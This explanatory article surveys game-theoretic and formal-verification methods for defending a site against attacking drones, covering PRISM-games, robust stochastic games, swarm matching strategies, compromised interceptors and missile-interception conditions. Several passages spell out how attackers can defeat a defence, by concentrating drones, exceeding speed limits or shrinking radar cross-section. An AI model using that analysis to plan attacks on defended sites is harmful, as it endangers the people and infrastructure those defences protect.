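Condon (1992), in *The complexity of stochastic games*, studied how hard these problems are when the players take turns and every chance event is a coin toss. Deciding which player has the better chance of winning is in both NP and co-NP, so either answer has a short proof. If the defender has the better chance, the proof lists her choice in each of her states, and a computer can quickly check it by finding the opponent's best reply. Finding the list is harder, and researchers have long looked for a polynomial-time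 method. They were still refining slower methods in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026).

### PRISM-games and a spoofed aircraft

PRISM-games is a version of PRISM for models with several players. It is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event over every possible run of a model. For the two routes, the engineer would enter the options and probabilities and then ask

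⟨⟨defender⟩⟩ Pmax=? [ F intercepted ],

which means "What is the greatest probability of an eventual interception that the defender can force?" The program returns the number and a strategy that achieves it. PRISM-games' *Case Studies* lists applications that include urban driving, aircraft power systems and attacks on computer networks.

Early versions required the players to take turns, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues added simultaneous choices. In the two-route example, the value is 0.40 if the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice, 0.80 if the attacker moves first, and 0.58 if they choose simultaneously.

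Elfar, Wang and Pajic (2019), in *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games*, used PRISM-games to plan the flight of an uncrewed aircraft whose satellite navigation is under attack. The aircraft must cross an 8 × 8 grid to reach a target without entering a hazard zone. To stay undetected, the attacker can shift each move by only one compass step, so an aircraft that tries to fly north may go north-east or north-west. After four such moves, it can be four cells away from its computed position. A human operator can try to find the true position from the camera picture, and her probability of success depends on both the true and computed positions.

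The aircraft doesn't know its true position, but PRISM-games assumes that every player can see the whole state. Elfar and colleagues solved this by having the aircraft make all its moves up to the next position check before the attacker makes its shifts, so the aircraft's choices cannot depend on an attack it could not detect. They proved that the reordered game matches the original at the moments when both sides know the true state. However, the attacker effectively knows the aircraft's next few moves in advance, which makes the result more conservative.

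The largest part of the game they analysed had 876,550 states and took about four minutes to build and solve. With fewer than three position checks, they could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target. With three, the probability of reaching it was 33.7% against the worst attacker and 94.4% against the most favourable one. The 33.7% guarantee depends on the limit of one compass step per move and also assumes that the attack cannot begin on the first move.

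A model of 876,550 states is about as large as a grid with three variables and 96 points per variable. Models without an opponent can be larger. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) describes a drone's search mission with 116 million states, in which the probability of success lay between 0.68 and 0.76. Even 116 million states are far too few to represent the flight of two manoeuvring drones in detail. Stochastic games suit decisions such as where to wait and when to check a position, with a few probabilities summarising the detailed flight.

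### When the probabilities are uncertain

Those probabilities come from trials, simulations or guesses, all of which contain errors. A robust Markov decision process replaces each exact set of probabilities with a range of possible ones and assumes the worst in that range. Researchers usually describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, which picks the probabilities after the decision-maker has acted.

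In the two-route example, suppose the defender knows three of the hit probabilities well but has estimated the fourth from trials. The estimate is 0.8 when the interceptor and attacker are both on the right. The table uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for this estimate.

| Trials | Hits | Lower end of the interval | Guaranteed probability of interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
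| 100 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

With only ten trials, the random defence guarantees barely more than always standing on the right. A hundred trials recover most of the difference, and the next 900 add little.

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended this idea to games in which the players choose simultaneously. When the players' aims are directly opposed, nature is treated as part of the opponent, and the problem becomes an ordinary two-player game. Their extension of PRISM-games solved models with more than two million states and took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities. Small uncertainties can add up over several steps. In a game between a radio user and a jammer, allowing an error of 0.01 in each probability cut the guaranteed chance of sending at least six messages in 12 time slots from 0.77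 to 0.71.

The standard method lets nature choose separately for each state and action. This makes the computation manageable, but the result is conservative because the model allows a quantity that is actually fixed, such as a steady wind, to vary during the encounter. The same happens when payload mass is treated as a disturbance.

The method of He and Parker can also understate risk. It requires each transition either to be impossible or to have a probability range that stays above zero. If the engineer leaves out an event, such as two sensors failing together, it remains impossible in the model however much the other ranges are widened.

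Other work since 2025 has produced faster algorithms. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), cited by He and Parker, solved a broad class of robust decision processes by turning them into turn-based games. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that a standard algorithm is fast when the range limits either the largest error in any one probability or the sum of the errors, but gives evidence that ranges of some other shapes are harder to handle. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove similar bounds on running time for more kinds of range and for turn-based games. Their bounds assume a fixed discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, much like a fixed chance that the encounter ends at each step.

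### Opponents who influence or predict chance

Averaging over a random condition assumes that the attacker doesn't time his attack around it. Suppose fog covers the site on 10% of nights, and an interceptor hits with probability 0.9 in clear air and 0.3 in fog. The average hit probability over all nights is 0.84. The attacker can't make fog, but he can wait for it, and then the hit probability is 0.3. A correct model treats the weather as random but lets the attacker see it before deciding whether to launch.

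An enemy can also change the probabilities. A smaller drone is harder to hit, so a hit probability measured against last year's drones is no more reliable than a maximum speed measured on them. The enemy may also cause interceptors to miss together when the defender relies on their misses being independent. Two interceptors that each hit with probability 0.9 stop 99% of attackers if their misses are independent, but only 90% if a single jammer makes both miss at the same time.

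It is better to make a probability depend on whatever the opponent controls. Elfar and colleagues did this by making the probability that a position check succeeds depend on the distance between the true and computed positions. This approach still requires data on how the probability changes, and the defender may have none for equipment she has never encountered.

Random defences have a weakness of their own, because they work only if the opponent cannot predict the choice. An attacker who sees the interceptor before choosing his route goes right when it is on the left and left when it is on the right. The rule with probability 4/11 then stops him with probability

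4/11 × 0.2 + 7/11 × 0.4 = 0.33,

which is worse than the 0.40 from always standing on the right. If he can see or predict the position in only some of his attacks, the random rule remains better as long as that share is below 5/7, or about 71%. The defender therefore has to hide the interceptor as well as randomise its position. She also needs a source of random numbers that the enemy cannot reproduce, which rules out a fixed rota or a software generator whose starting value he could learn.

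### Opponents with other aims

These calculations treat the game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, because it covers every strategy open to him, but it may be lower than the defender could achieve by using what she knows about his aims. Suppose the left route leads to a power station that the attacker values three times as much as the target on the right. If the defender places the interceptor on the left with probability 0.7, the attacker gets through with probability 0.25 on the left and 0.62 on the right. Since 3 × 0.25 is more than 0.62, he still prefers the left, and she stops him with probability 0.75 instead of the guaranteed 0.58. If she has misjudged his aims and he goes right, she stops him with probability only 0.38.

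Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyse games whose players have different aims by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. This suits two robots that share a corridor and both want to avoid a collision. Against an enemy it is much weaker than a guarantee, because it does not cover what happens if the enemy departs from the equilibrium strategy, whether through error or because the engineer has misjudged the enemy's aims. Work by He and Parker shows that when the probabilities are known only to lie within a range, there may be no pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium across the whole range, even if every exact set of probabilities in it has one.

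*Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021) makes another compromise by assuming a fair opponent, who cannot refuse an option forever if it keeps coming up. One of its examples is again a surveillance drone with a human operator. It is reasonable to assume that an operator will eventually hand over control, but an enemy can refuse an option for as long as refusing helps him.

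A zero-sum model can also define success incorrectly. An enemy who sends cheap drones to use up the defender's interceptors wants her to shoot them down. If the model counts each interception as a win, the optimal strategy under that model would be to do what the enemy wants. To avoid this, the engineer has to include the number of remaining interceptors in the state and define success over the whole campaign, including the attack that follows the cheap drones.

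## Swarm against swarm

An attacker with many cheap drones can send them together, so the defender of a site may need a guarantee that covers the whole group. In principle, the defender could treat the encounter as one large game and compute its safe set on a grid. Suppose each vehicle has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and the grid has 100 points per variable. A game between one interceptor and one attacker needs 10⁶ points in relative coordinates. Ten interceptors and ten attackers have 60 variables, or 10¹²⁰ points. Using coordinates relative to one vehicle removes only three variables and still leaves 10¹¹⁴ points.

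Methods that avoid the grid have not closed this gap. The sampling method of Molu and colleagues handled a game with 15 vehicles, but 14 of them chased a single evader. When two groups meet, the defenders must also choose which attacker each of them chases, and the best choice depends on every vehicle's position.

### How hard pursuit is with many players

In Cops and Robbers, k cops and one robber stand at the junctions of a road network. The two sides take turns, and each player can stay put or move to a neighbouring junction. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber. In *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete*, Kinnersley (2013) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every network and every k, whether k cops can catch the robber. Goldstein and Reingold had conjectured this in 1995, after proving it for networks with one-way roads and for games with given starting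 positions.

The difficulty comes from the number of cops. On a network with n junctions, k cops and one robber have at most n^(k+1) possible arrangements, so the running time is polynomial in n for any fixed k. But with 100 junctions, there are up to a million arrangements for two cops and 10²² for ten.

These theorems do not directly apply to aircraft, because the hard cases are specially constructed networks, and aircraft are not confined to networks. But continuous games can be just as hard. *Continuous Alternation* (Reif and Tate, 1993) proves that solving a pursuit game among obstacles in three dimensions can take exponential time, even with only two players. *Escaping a Polygon* (2020) proves a related hardness result for many pursuers and escapers moving along branching tracks. For differential games in general, *Computability Aspects of Differential Games in Euclidian Spaces* (2019)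 shows that no algorithm can always decide who wins, even in one dimension.

No program will quickly solve every pursuit game with many players, but a particular game may still be easy. Reif and Tate note that if both players are points and the pursuer is at least as fast as the evader, comparing their shortest distances to the goal determines who wins. They also give a polynomial-time method that finds a winning strategy for the evader, provided one exists that keeps the evader at least a fixed distance from the pursuer and all obstacles.

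### Matching defenders to attackers

Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*, replace the large game with many small ones:

1. For each defender and each attacker, solve the game in which only those two take part.
2. Draw a graph with the defenders on one side and the attackers on the other. Join a defender to an attacker if the defender is certain to stop him.
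3. Find a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines in which no defender and no attacker appears twice.
4. Send each matched defender after its partner, using the winning rule from the two-player game.

If the matching has m pairs, the defenders stop at least m of the N attackers, so at most N − m get through.

Suppose the site now has three identical interceptors at its centre, and its sensors simultaneously detect four attackers at 3,000 m. Under the site's assumptions, each interceptor can stop any one attacker, so the graph contains all 12 possible lines. A maximum matching has three pairs, so at most one attacker gets through.

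The best pairs are less obvious if the interceptors wait in different places. Another site, for example, has three interceptors and faces attackers A, B, C and D.

| Interceptor's post | Attackers it is certain to stop |
|---|---|
| North | A, B |
| East | B |
| South | C, D |

If the northern interceptor chases B, the eastern one has no target it is sure to stop, and two attackers may get through. A matching program, which runs in polynomial time, searches for chains of reassignments that let one more interceptor be paired with a target. Here it moves the northern interceptor to A, which frees B for the eastern one, and again at most one attacker gets through.

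The bound holds even if the attackers coordinate perfectly, because each defender's rule works against anything its own attacker does. But it assumes that the other attackers cannot block, jam or shoot down that defender, and that defenders don't get in each other's way.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a game with four defenders and four equally fast attackers among obstacles. Because the players were all alike, one solution of the two-player game was enough. Computing it on a grid with four variables and 45 points per variable took about 30 minutes on a laptop. Ten defenders and ten attackers, all with different speeds, would require 100 solutions and about 50 hours, but the engineer could compute these before any attack. During the encounter, a program only has to look up the results and update the matching. The matching can grow as players move, and it never shrinks if each matched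 defender follows its winning rule.

The matching in this test had four pairs, so no attacker could get through. A faster approximation of the two-player game gave a sound but conservative answer. It found only three pairs, so it could not rule out one attacker reaching the target.

Matching is conservative even when the two-player solutions are exact, because it counts only one capture per defender. At the site, an interceptor flying head-on at an attacker meets it 40 s after detection, 1,200 m from the centre. If the interceptor survived, it could also catch a second attacker flying straight in within about 9° of the first. To account for such cases, *Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Hu, Bui and Chen, 2023) solves the game of two attackers against one defender directly, then assigns the defenders using integer programming, which optimises whole-number choices.

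### Defenders who work in teams

Matching also misses captures that take two defenders. Suppose two defenders stand 200 m apart on a long straight wall, and an attacker as fast as they are is 120 m out, opposite the midpoint between them. Neither defender is certain to stop it alone. If only the left defender were there, the attacker could fly 156 m diagonally to the right defender's position, which is 200 m from the left defender. The graph therefore has no lines, and matching guarantees nothing, even though the two defenders can stop the attacker together.

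But together the guards are certain to stop him. They run towards each other and meet after 100 m, before the attacker can cover the 120 m to the wall. One of them must be directly opposite him at some moment before they meet. From then on, that guard can match his sideways movement and be there when he reaches the wall.

*Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) builds such pincer movements into the defence of a closed perimeter. The defenders move only along the perimeter, are at least as fast as the attackers and can each make one capture. The method runs in polynomial time and is provably optimal for some starting positions. With 40 defenders against 39 attackers that started close to the perimeter and could choose their formation, the method's upper bound was about 20 intrusions, and the bound for plain matching was up to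 about 15 higher.

Ten pursuers can form 1,023 teams, but not all of them need to be considered. *Matching-Based Capture Strategies for 3D Heterogeneous Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Yan, Duan and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a team of faster pursuers can keep an attacker from reaching the ground in three dimensions, at most three of its members are needed. That leaves 175 teams. Choosing among them is still NP-hard, because a pursuer cannot serve in two teams at once.

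The fast method assigns single pursuers first, then pairs from those left over, then groups of three. It always finds at least a third as many captures as the best assignment. If the best assignment stops nine attackers, the method might guarantee only three, but the assigned teams can make every capture it counts.

Assigning pursuers in teams can leave more attackers unopposed. In an example from *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019), five pursuers face six attackers that fly at 70% of the pursuers' speed. Two pursuers take one attacker each and another two team up against a third attacker, so the guarantee covers only three of the six.

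*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) also splits a large game into small ones and regroups the players at every step. It acknowledges that such splitting can capture only limited coordination across a whole team.

### One attacker too many

For the site, a maximum matching shows that at most one of four attackers gets through. The attackers can make sure that one does by flying straight in from the north, east, south and west. No interceptor can meet any of them until 40 s after detection, and any attacker not stopped by then crosses the circle about 4 s later. An interceptor covers only 267 m in that time, while the next attacker's crossing point is more than 1,500 m away, so each interceptor can stop only one attacker and the fourth gets in. The defender can therefore guarantee to keep three attackers out of the circle, but not four.

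Shishika and colleagues prove a similar result for a perimeter. For any two defenders, some attackers may be able to reach the stretch of perimeter between them before either defender does. Only defenders already on that stretch can stop these attackers, and each can stop one. If two defenders are on the stretch and three such attackers head for it, at least one gets in, even if dozens of other defenders stand elsewhere on the perimeter. An outnumbered enemy can therefore win by concentrating its drones.

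A contract that assumes at most three attackers guarantees nothing against four. The engineer can instead prove that if n attackers arrive, at most n − 3 get through, or none if n is three or less. This guarantee holds for any n, but it may be of little use. If four attackers arrive and three are decoys, the one that gets through may be the only one carrying a warhead.

Having as many defenders as attackers is not always enough either. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) simulates three defenders that receive information late against three attackers. Stopping one of the attackers takes two defenders, so another attacker is left unopposed and reaches the target. The outcome also depends on when the attackers arrive. In an example from *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (2025), one defender captures two intruders that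 arrive in turn but cannot stop the third.

Estimates of how many defenders a large battle requires depend heavily on the model. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) considers an attack by 50 drones. Its simplest model of losses requires 21 defenders, while two models that link the losses on each side require about 52 and 65. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that a defence needs about twice as many drones as the effective number of attackers. But if the defenders' weapons have too short a range, this number can rise by a factor of 10 to 100. These figures can help a planner decide how many interceptors to buy, but they don't guarantee the outcome of any one attack.

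### Simulated swarms

Recent simulations include details that the proofs leave out, but they usually fix the attackers' behaviour. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested three rules for 10 to 16 guard drones against 8 to 12 attackers making evasive turns.

| Guards' rule | Average share of attackers stopped | Chance of stopping every attacker |
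|---|---|---|
| Chase the nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| Spread the guards over the attackers | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Plan against an opponent who responds | 99.1% | 96.8% |

Guards that chase the nearest attacker stop about four in five attackers on average, but they rarely stop every attacker in an attack, as a site that cannot survive one hit requires.

The 96.8% is not a worst-case guarantee. The best rule plans against an intelligent opponent, but the simulated attackers chose their evasive turns in advance and could not see the guards. The guards were also faster, had perfect information about every drone and could communicate without limit.

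Imperfect sensors can let many more attackers through. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) reports that its method stopped 99.9% of attackers with perfect sensing and 85.6% when sensors could miss them. The paper also proves limits on the average time needed to stop a swarm, but a single encounter could last longer.

*Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (Vijay, 2026) examines cases where several matchings of pursuers to attackers guarantee the same number of captures. A program that selects a matching by that number alone may send two pursuers across each other's paths. Choosing the matching with the highest interceptions raised the average from 3.20 to 3.91 captures when three pursuers faced ten attackers. The guaranteed number of captures did not change, and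 most of the attackers still got through.

Most of these methods need defenders that are faster than the attackers. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) instead places slower defenders in a ring around the target before the attack. Each defender takes 0.3 to 0.5 ms to compute its next move, and this hardly changes as the number of defenders grows from 10 to 50. But the method assumes that defenders outnumber attackers and that the attackers approach from sufficiently different directions, and an enemy can violate the second assumption by flying its drones close together.

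The defenders in this ring pass information only to their neighbours. In a ring of 50, a message may need 25 steps to reach the far side. If the enemy jams one link, messages can still travel the other way round, but if it jams two, the ring splits into two groups that cannot share information. Plain matching can depend less on communication, because once each interceptor has a target and can track it, it can follow its two-player rule without further messages. Losing communication then prevents the defenders from improving the matching but does not invalidate the original bound.

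### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A defender may also want to prove that her own drones follow their rules of cooperation, such as "no two interceptors ever claim the same attacker", however many she launches. An ordinary model checker examines each swarm size separately, so it can never cover all of them. Parameterised verification treats the number of drones as an unknown. Some kinds of system have a cutoff, a size at which a successful check proves the property for every larger size.

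*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) shows how much time this saves. An ordinary model checker had not finished building its model of 90 robots after an hour. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program proved the property for any number of robots by checking a system of two in less than 0.1 s.

Not every system has a usable cutoff. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies robots without memory that move between places on a ring of unknown size. An algorithm can decide whether the robots are safe on rings of every size if they act in step, but no algorithm can do so in general if each acts at its own pace. Real drones rarely act exactly in step, so the designer may have to choose simpler rules of cooperation to make a proof possible. Such a proof covers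 only the rules, so it cannot show that a drone will reach its target in time.

### Compromised members

Some of the defender's interceptors may fail or come under enemy control. If a matching has m pairs and f interceptors do nothing, each idle interceptor breaks at most one pair, so the others still stop at least m − f attackers. With three interceptors against four attackers, one idle interceptor raises the number of attackers that may get through from one to two. A hijacked interceptor that rams another interceptor can break two pairs.

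The defender can add spare interceptors, but how many she needs depends on whether she can detect failures in time. If she can't, she has to send f + 1 interceptors after every attacker, because all f bad ones might be chasing the same attacker. Against four attackers, with one bad interceptor, she then needs eight interceptors. If she can detect the failure and replace the bad interceptor, five may be enough. At the site, a replacement can reach the circle before an attacker flying straight in only if it launches within about 28 s of the attacker being detected, which is 8 s after the normal launch.

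A partly working drone can do more harm than one that has stopped. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes this finding by Winfield and Nembrini for one set of swarm rules. An interceptor that reports it is ready but cannot launch might keep its target, while a silent one's target would pass to a working interceptor. The survey also describes how Kouvaros and Lomuscio inserted faults into a model of the same rules to find what ratio of faulty to working robots the swarm could tolerate.

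Compromised drones can also send false information. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses a method in which each robot discards up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own. Suppose an interceptor estimates that an attacker will arrive in 90 s, and its neighbors report 88, 91, 92 and 300 s. With F = 1, it discards 88 and 300 and averages 90, 91 and 92 to get 91 s. If a second compromised neighbor reports 300 s instead of 92, one false value remains and the average rises to about 160 s.

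The method guarantees that the honest robots will agree if the network is sufficiently well connected. The number of malicious robots it can tolerate, F, never exceeds (n − 1)/2 for n robots, so a group of ten can tolerate at most four. Checking the connections is hard because the condition covers every pair of non-overlapping groups of robots, and 20 robots can form about 1.7 billion such pairs.

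Other tasks have different limits. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes a protocol that lets robots agree on what they have observed even if 4 out of 12, or 16 out of 48, are faulty. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) covers robots that take turns moving and have to gather at one point. It extends the guarantee from one malicious robot to a number that grows with the swarm. Whether such robots can tolerate a constant fraction of malicious members is still open.

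A larger swarm tolerates more bad members only if an enemy has to compromise them separately. If all the drones run the same software, one flaw could give the enemy control of every drone at once. A limit on f therefore needs evidence that the drones do not share such a flaw, for example because they run independently written software.

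## How wide the envelope can be before the guarantee is empty

Defending the site against a single attacker is simple enough to solve by hand. The interceptor launches from the centre 20 s after detection and flies at 60 m/s, so it can reach a point p, at distance |p| from the centre, 20 + |p|/60 seconds after detection. An attacker with top speed v, detected at point A, can reach p in |p − A|/v seconds. The defence can hold only if every point the attacker can reach before the interceptor lies outside the 1,000 m circle.

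Every point on the circle is 1,000 m from the centre, so the interceptor needs 36.7 s to reach any of them. The attacker's shortest route to the circle is 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000 m. He gets there first unless

2,000 ≥ v(20 + 1,000/60), which means v ≤ 54.5 m/s.

This proves that the defence fails above 54.5 m/s. Proving that it holds below that speed also requires a steering rule that works without knowing where the attacker is going. Under one such rule, the interceptor matches the attacker's movement across the line joining the two drones and uses the rest of its speed to fly along that line towards the attacker. If the attacker flies at 45 m/s or less, the gap closes at 15 m/s or more. The attacker's region can only shrink under this rule, and nothing the attacker does before the launch can enlarge it. The interceptor therefore reaches the attacker inside the attacker's original region,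 which lies outside the circle.

Isaacs suggested a geometric method of this kind for guarding an area when both sides are equally fast, according to *Guarding a Target Set from a Single Attacker in the Euclidean Space* (2021). *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* adds a late start for the defender. In its result, as in the site's, both sides do best by flying straight to the same point at full speed, with the attacker ahead by the length of the delay.

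| Attacker's top speed (m/s) | Detection range needed (m) | Closest he can get to the centre if detected at 3,000 m (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| 45 | 2,650 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 2,833 | 1,091 |
| 54.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 3,200 | 900 |
| Above 60 | No range is enough | 0 |

As the attacker's speed increases up to 60 m/s, he gains ground gradually. Above 60 m/s the guarantee disappears at once, because he can go round the interceptor. At 65 m/s, for example, he can approach it and then fly diagonally, at 61 m/s sideways and 22 m/s forwards. The interceptor cannot match his sideways speed, so it can never get in front of him. Bakolas (2015) calls it well known that a slower pursuer cannot win such a game. An attacker who flies a fixed course is easier to stop. *Basic Engagement Zones*, a 2023 paper on the areas a pursuer threatens, notes that a pursuer may still catch a faster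 vehicle that does not react.

More interceptors can help against a faster attacker, but only if they start in the right places. In *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader* (2020), three pursuers spaced evenly around an evader can block every direction if each flies at least 87% as fast as the evader. Three interceptors at 60 m/s could therefore enclose an attacker flying at up to 69 m/s, but not if they wait together at the centre of a site.

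### How wrong the assumptions can be

The attacker's speed can exceed the assumed 45 m/s by about 21%, reaching 54.5 m/s, before the guarantee fails. An enemy using the same airframe would need 78% more motor power to reach that speed. The margin on detection range is smaller, because the guarantee fails if the sensors first detect the attacker at less than 2,650 m, which is 12% below the assumed range. If the sensors are radars, the enemy can reduce the detection range that far by cutting the drone's radar cross-section by 39%.

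These margins apply only if everything else is as assumed. Suppose the detection range is 2,800 m and the launch takes 24 s. The defence could tolerate either change alone, but with both it can stop attackers only up to 44.3 m/s. If speed and range are both wrong, the guarantee fails once the true speed is 7.5% higher than assumed and the true range is 7.5% lower.

Wind uses up the margin in a similar way. If 45 m/s is the attacker's speed through the air, a moderate breeze of 6.7 m/s from behind is enough to let the attacker through, because it speeds up the attacker and slows the interceptor flying out to meet it.

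### Asking which opponents the system can withstand

In the calculation for the site, the engineer finds the limits at which the guarantee fails and compares them with what the enemy might have, rather than following the usual order of choosing an envelope and then checking whether the guarantee holds. An intelligence analyst then only has to judge whether the drone could exceed 54.5 m/s, not estimate its exact top speed.

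Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, apply this approach to systems with a finite number of states. They start with a system that is safe in its expected environment, then let the environment make moves that the original model did not include. Their program finds every set of extra moves that the system can tolerate and that cannot be enlarged without making the system unsafe. The analyst can first exclude moves that are physically impossible.

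There may be several largest sets, because two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, the site can tolerate a speed of 54.5 m/s with detection at 3,000 m, or 45 m/s with detection at 2,650 m, but not 54.5 m/s with detection at 2,650 m. A single number for each assumption would not show which combinations the site can tolerate.

Meira-Góes and colleagues studied the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. In the expected routine, a nurse selects X-ray or electron mode, presses enter, waits for a "beam ready" message and fires the beam. An ordinary check finds both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, safe in this routine, but the older machine tolerates strictly more deviations from it. If the nurse selects electron mode, then goes back and changes to X-ray, the Therac-25 can fire before the part that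 spreads the beam safely has rotated into place. The Therac-20 has a hardware interlock that prevents this. When the researchers changed the Therac-25's software to block the keyboard until the part was in position, it became as robust as the Therac-20.

The number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of possible moves. An environment with five states and nine actions has 225 possible moves, and so about 5 × 10⁶⁷ sets of moves. The program treated the search as a game and skipped redundant cases, which let it analyse each of its examples in under 5 s. In one example, a model of London's Oyster travel card, it found no tolerable deviation, meaning the system was safe only if passengers behaved exactly as expected.

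A calculated limit can also be lower than the true one. Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, derive a steering rule for a pursuer that cannot turn instantly, and an evader speed limit below which capture is guaranteed. The limit depends only on the pursuer's speed, turn rate and capture radius, so the designer can calculate it without knowing the evader's speed. For a pursuer that moves at 0.5 m/s, the limit is 0.242 m/s. The optimal rule for the same game would catch any evader slower than the pursuer, but it switches abruptly between full turn and none. Patra and colleagues give up about half the range of speeds in exchange for smooth steering and a simple proof. Their bounds are also conservative. In one test the guaranteed capture time was 7.89 s, while the longest simulated chase took 1.61 s. An engineer whose guarantee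 fails at a certain limit should therefore check whether a better rule or proof would extend it before buying new equipment.

### Info-gap robustness

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory uses the distance to failure to choose between designs. The analyst starts with her best estimate and surrounds it with a family of sets U(h) that grow with h, the horizon of uncertainty. The robustness of a design is

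ĥ = the largest h for which the requirement holds for everything in U(h).

For the site, U(h) could contain all speeds up to 45(1 + h) m/s, which gives ĥ = 0.21. This calculation needs no probabilities. In *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, Ben-Haim (2015) advises military planners to choose the decision that achieves their critical goals over "the widest range of surprise".

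The better design can depend on the size of the circle the site requires. For a 500 m circle, the present interceptor would tolerate attackers up to 60 m/s, while an alternative that flies at 55 m/s but launches after 10 s would tolerate attackers up to 55 m/s. The two are almost equal at 1,000 m. For a 1,200 m circle, the present interceptor would tolerate attackers up to 45 m/s and the alternative up to 55 m/s.

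*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) explains why past behaviour cannot establish a firm bound on what an intelligent opponent will do. What people do depends on what they know, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. Even a record of every drone an enemy has flown therefore cannot establish a firm bound on what the next one will do.

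Critics object that info-gap theory does not solve this problem either. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* argues that its robustness is local, because it is measured outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong, and that the method is really ordinary worst-case analysis. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) supports the second point by showing that, under mild conditions, the info-gap solution for each h is also a worst-case solution. The first objection is a good reason to report the limit of 54.5 m/s rather than the margin of 21%. The limit is still correct if the enemy's drone actually flies at 70 m/s, but the margin is then meaningless because it is measured from the wrong estimate.

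### The advantage an interceptor missile needs

Designers of interceptor missiles have long worked with limits of this kind. Gutman developed guidance rules from a game in which both sides have bounded acceleration, and Shinar extended them to vehicles that respond with a lag, as Mudrik and Oshman (2026) recount in *Unified Estimation-Guidance Framework Based on Bayesian Decision Theory*. Two ratios determine what the interceptor can guarantee:

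μ = a_P/a_E and ε = τ_E/τ_P.

Here a is the maximum sideways acceleration, τ is the time constant of the response, and P and E stand for pursuer and evader. A vehicle with a time constant of 0.2 s reaches 63% of a commanded acceleration in that time. The ratio μ compares how hard the two can turn, and the product με compares how quickly they can start to turn.

Hayoun and Shima (2017), in *Necessary Conditions for "Hit-to-Kill" in Missile Interception Engagements*, give the exact condition for there to be any starting positions from which the interceptor can guarantee a direct hit. If both vehicles respond instantly, the condition is μ ≥ 1. If both have a simple lag, it is

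με > 1, or με = 1 with μ ≥ 1.

Quickness matters so much because neither vehicle has time to reach full acceleration in the last moments before impact. An interceptor that turns harder than its target but responds too slowly can guarantee nothing. One that is only quicker has some winning positions, but it also needs μ > 1 for the guarantee to extend to long engagements.

*Kill-Probability-Maximization Guidance* (2026) simulates a missile defence in which the interceptor can pull 45 g, the target can pull 20 g, and both have time constants of 0.2 s, so μ and με are both 2.25. The target could more than double its acceleration before the condition failed, but it could also defeat the guarantee at 20 g by cutting its time constant below 0.089 s. An outsider may be able to estimate the target's maximum acceleration from its shape and size, but the time constant depends partly on its actuators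 and autopilot software.

The condition also assumes perfect information. Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance*, state that noisy and delayed measurements make the guarantee unattainable in practice, because a well-timed turn can force a miss before the interceptor detects the turn. With the figures above, a target that reverses its turn 0.2 s before impact ends up about 2 m from its predicted position. An engineer can allow for this with a warhead effective at several metres, but must then redo the calculation for the larger kill radius.

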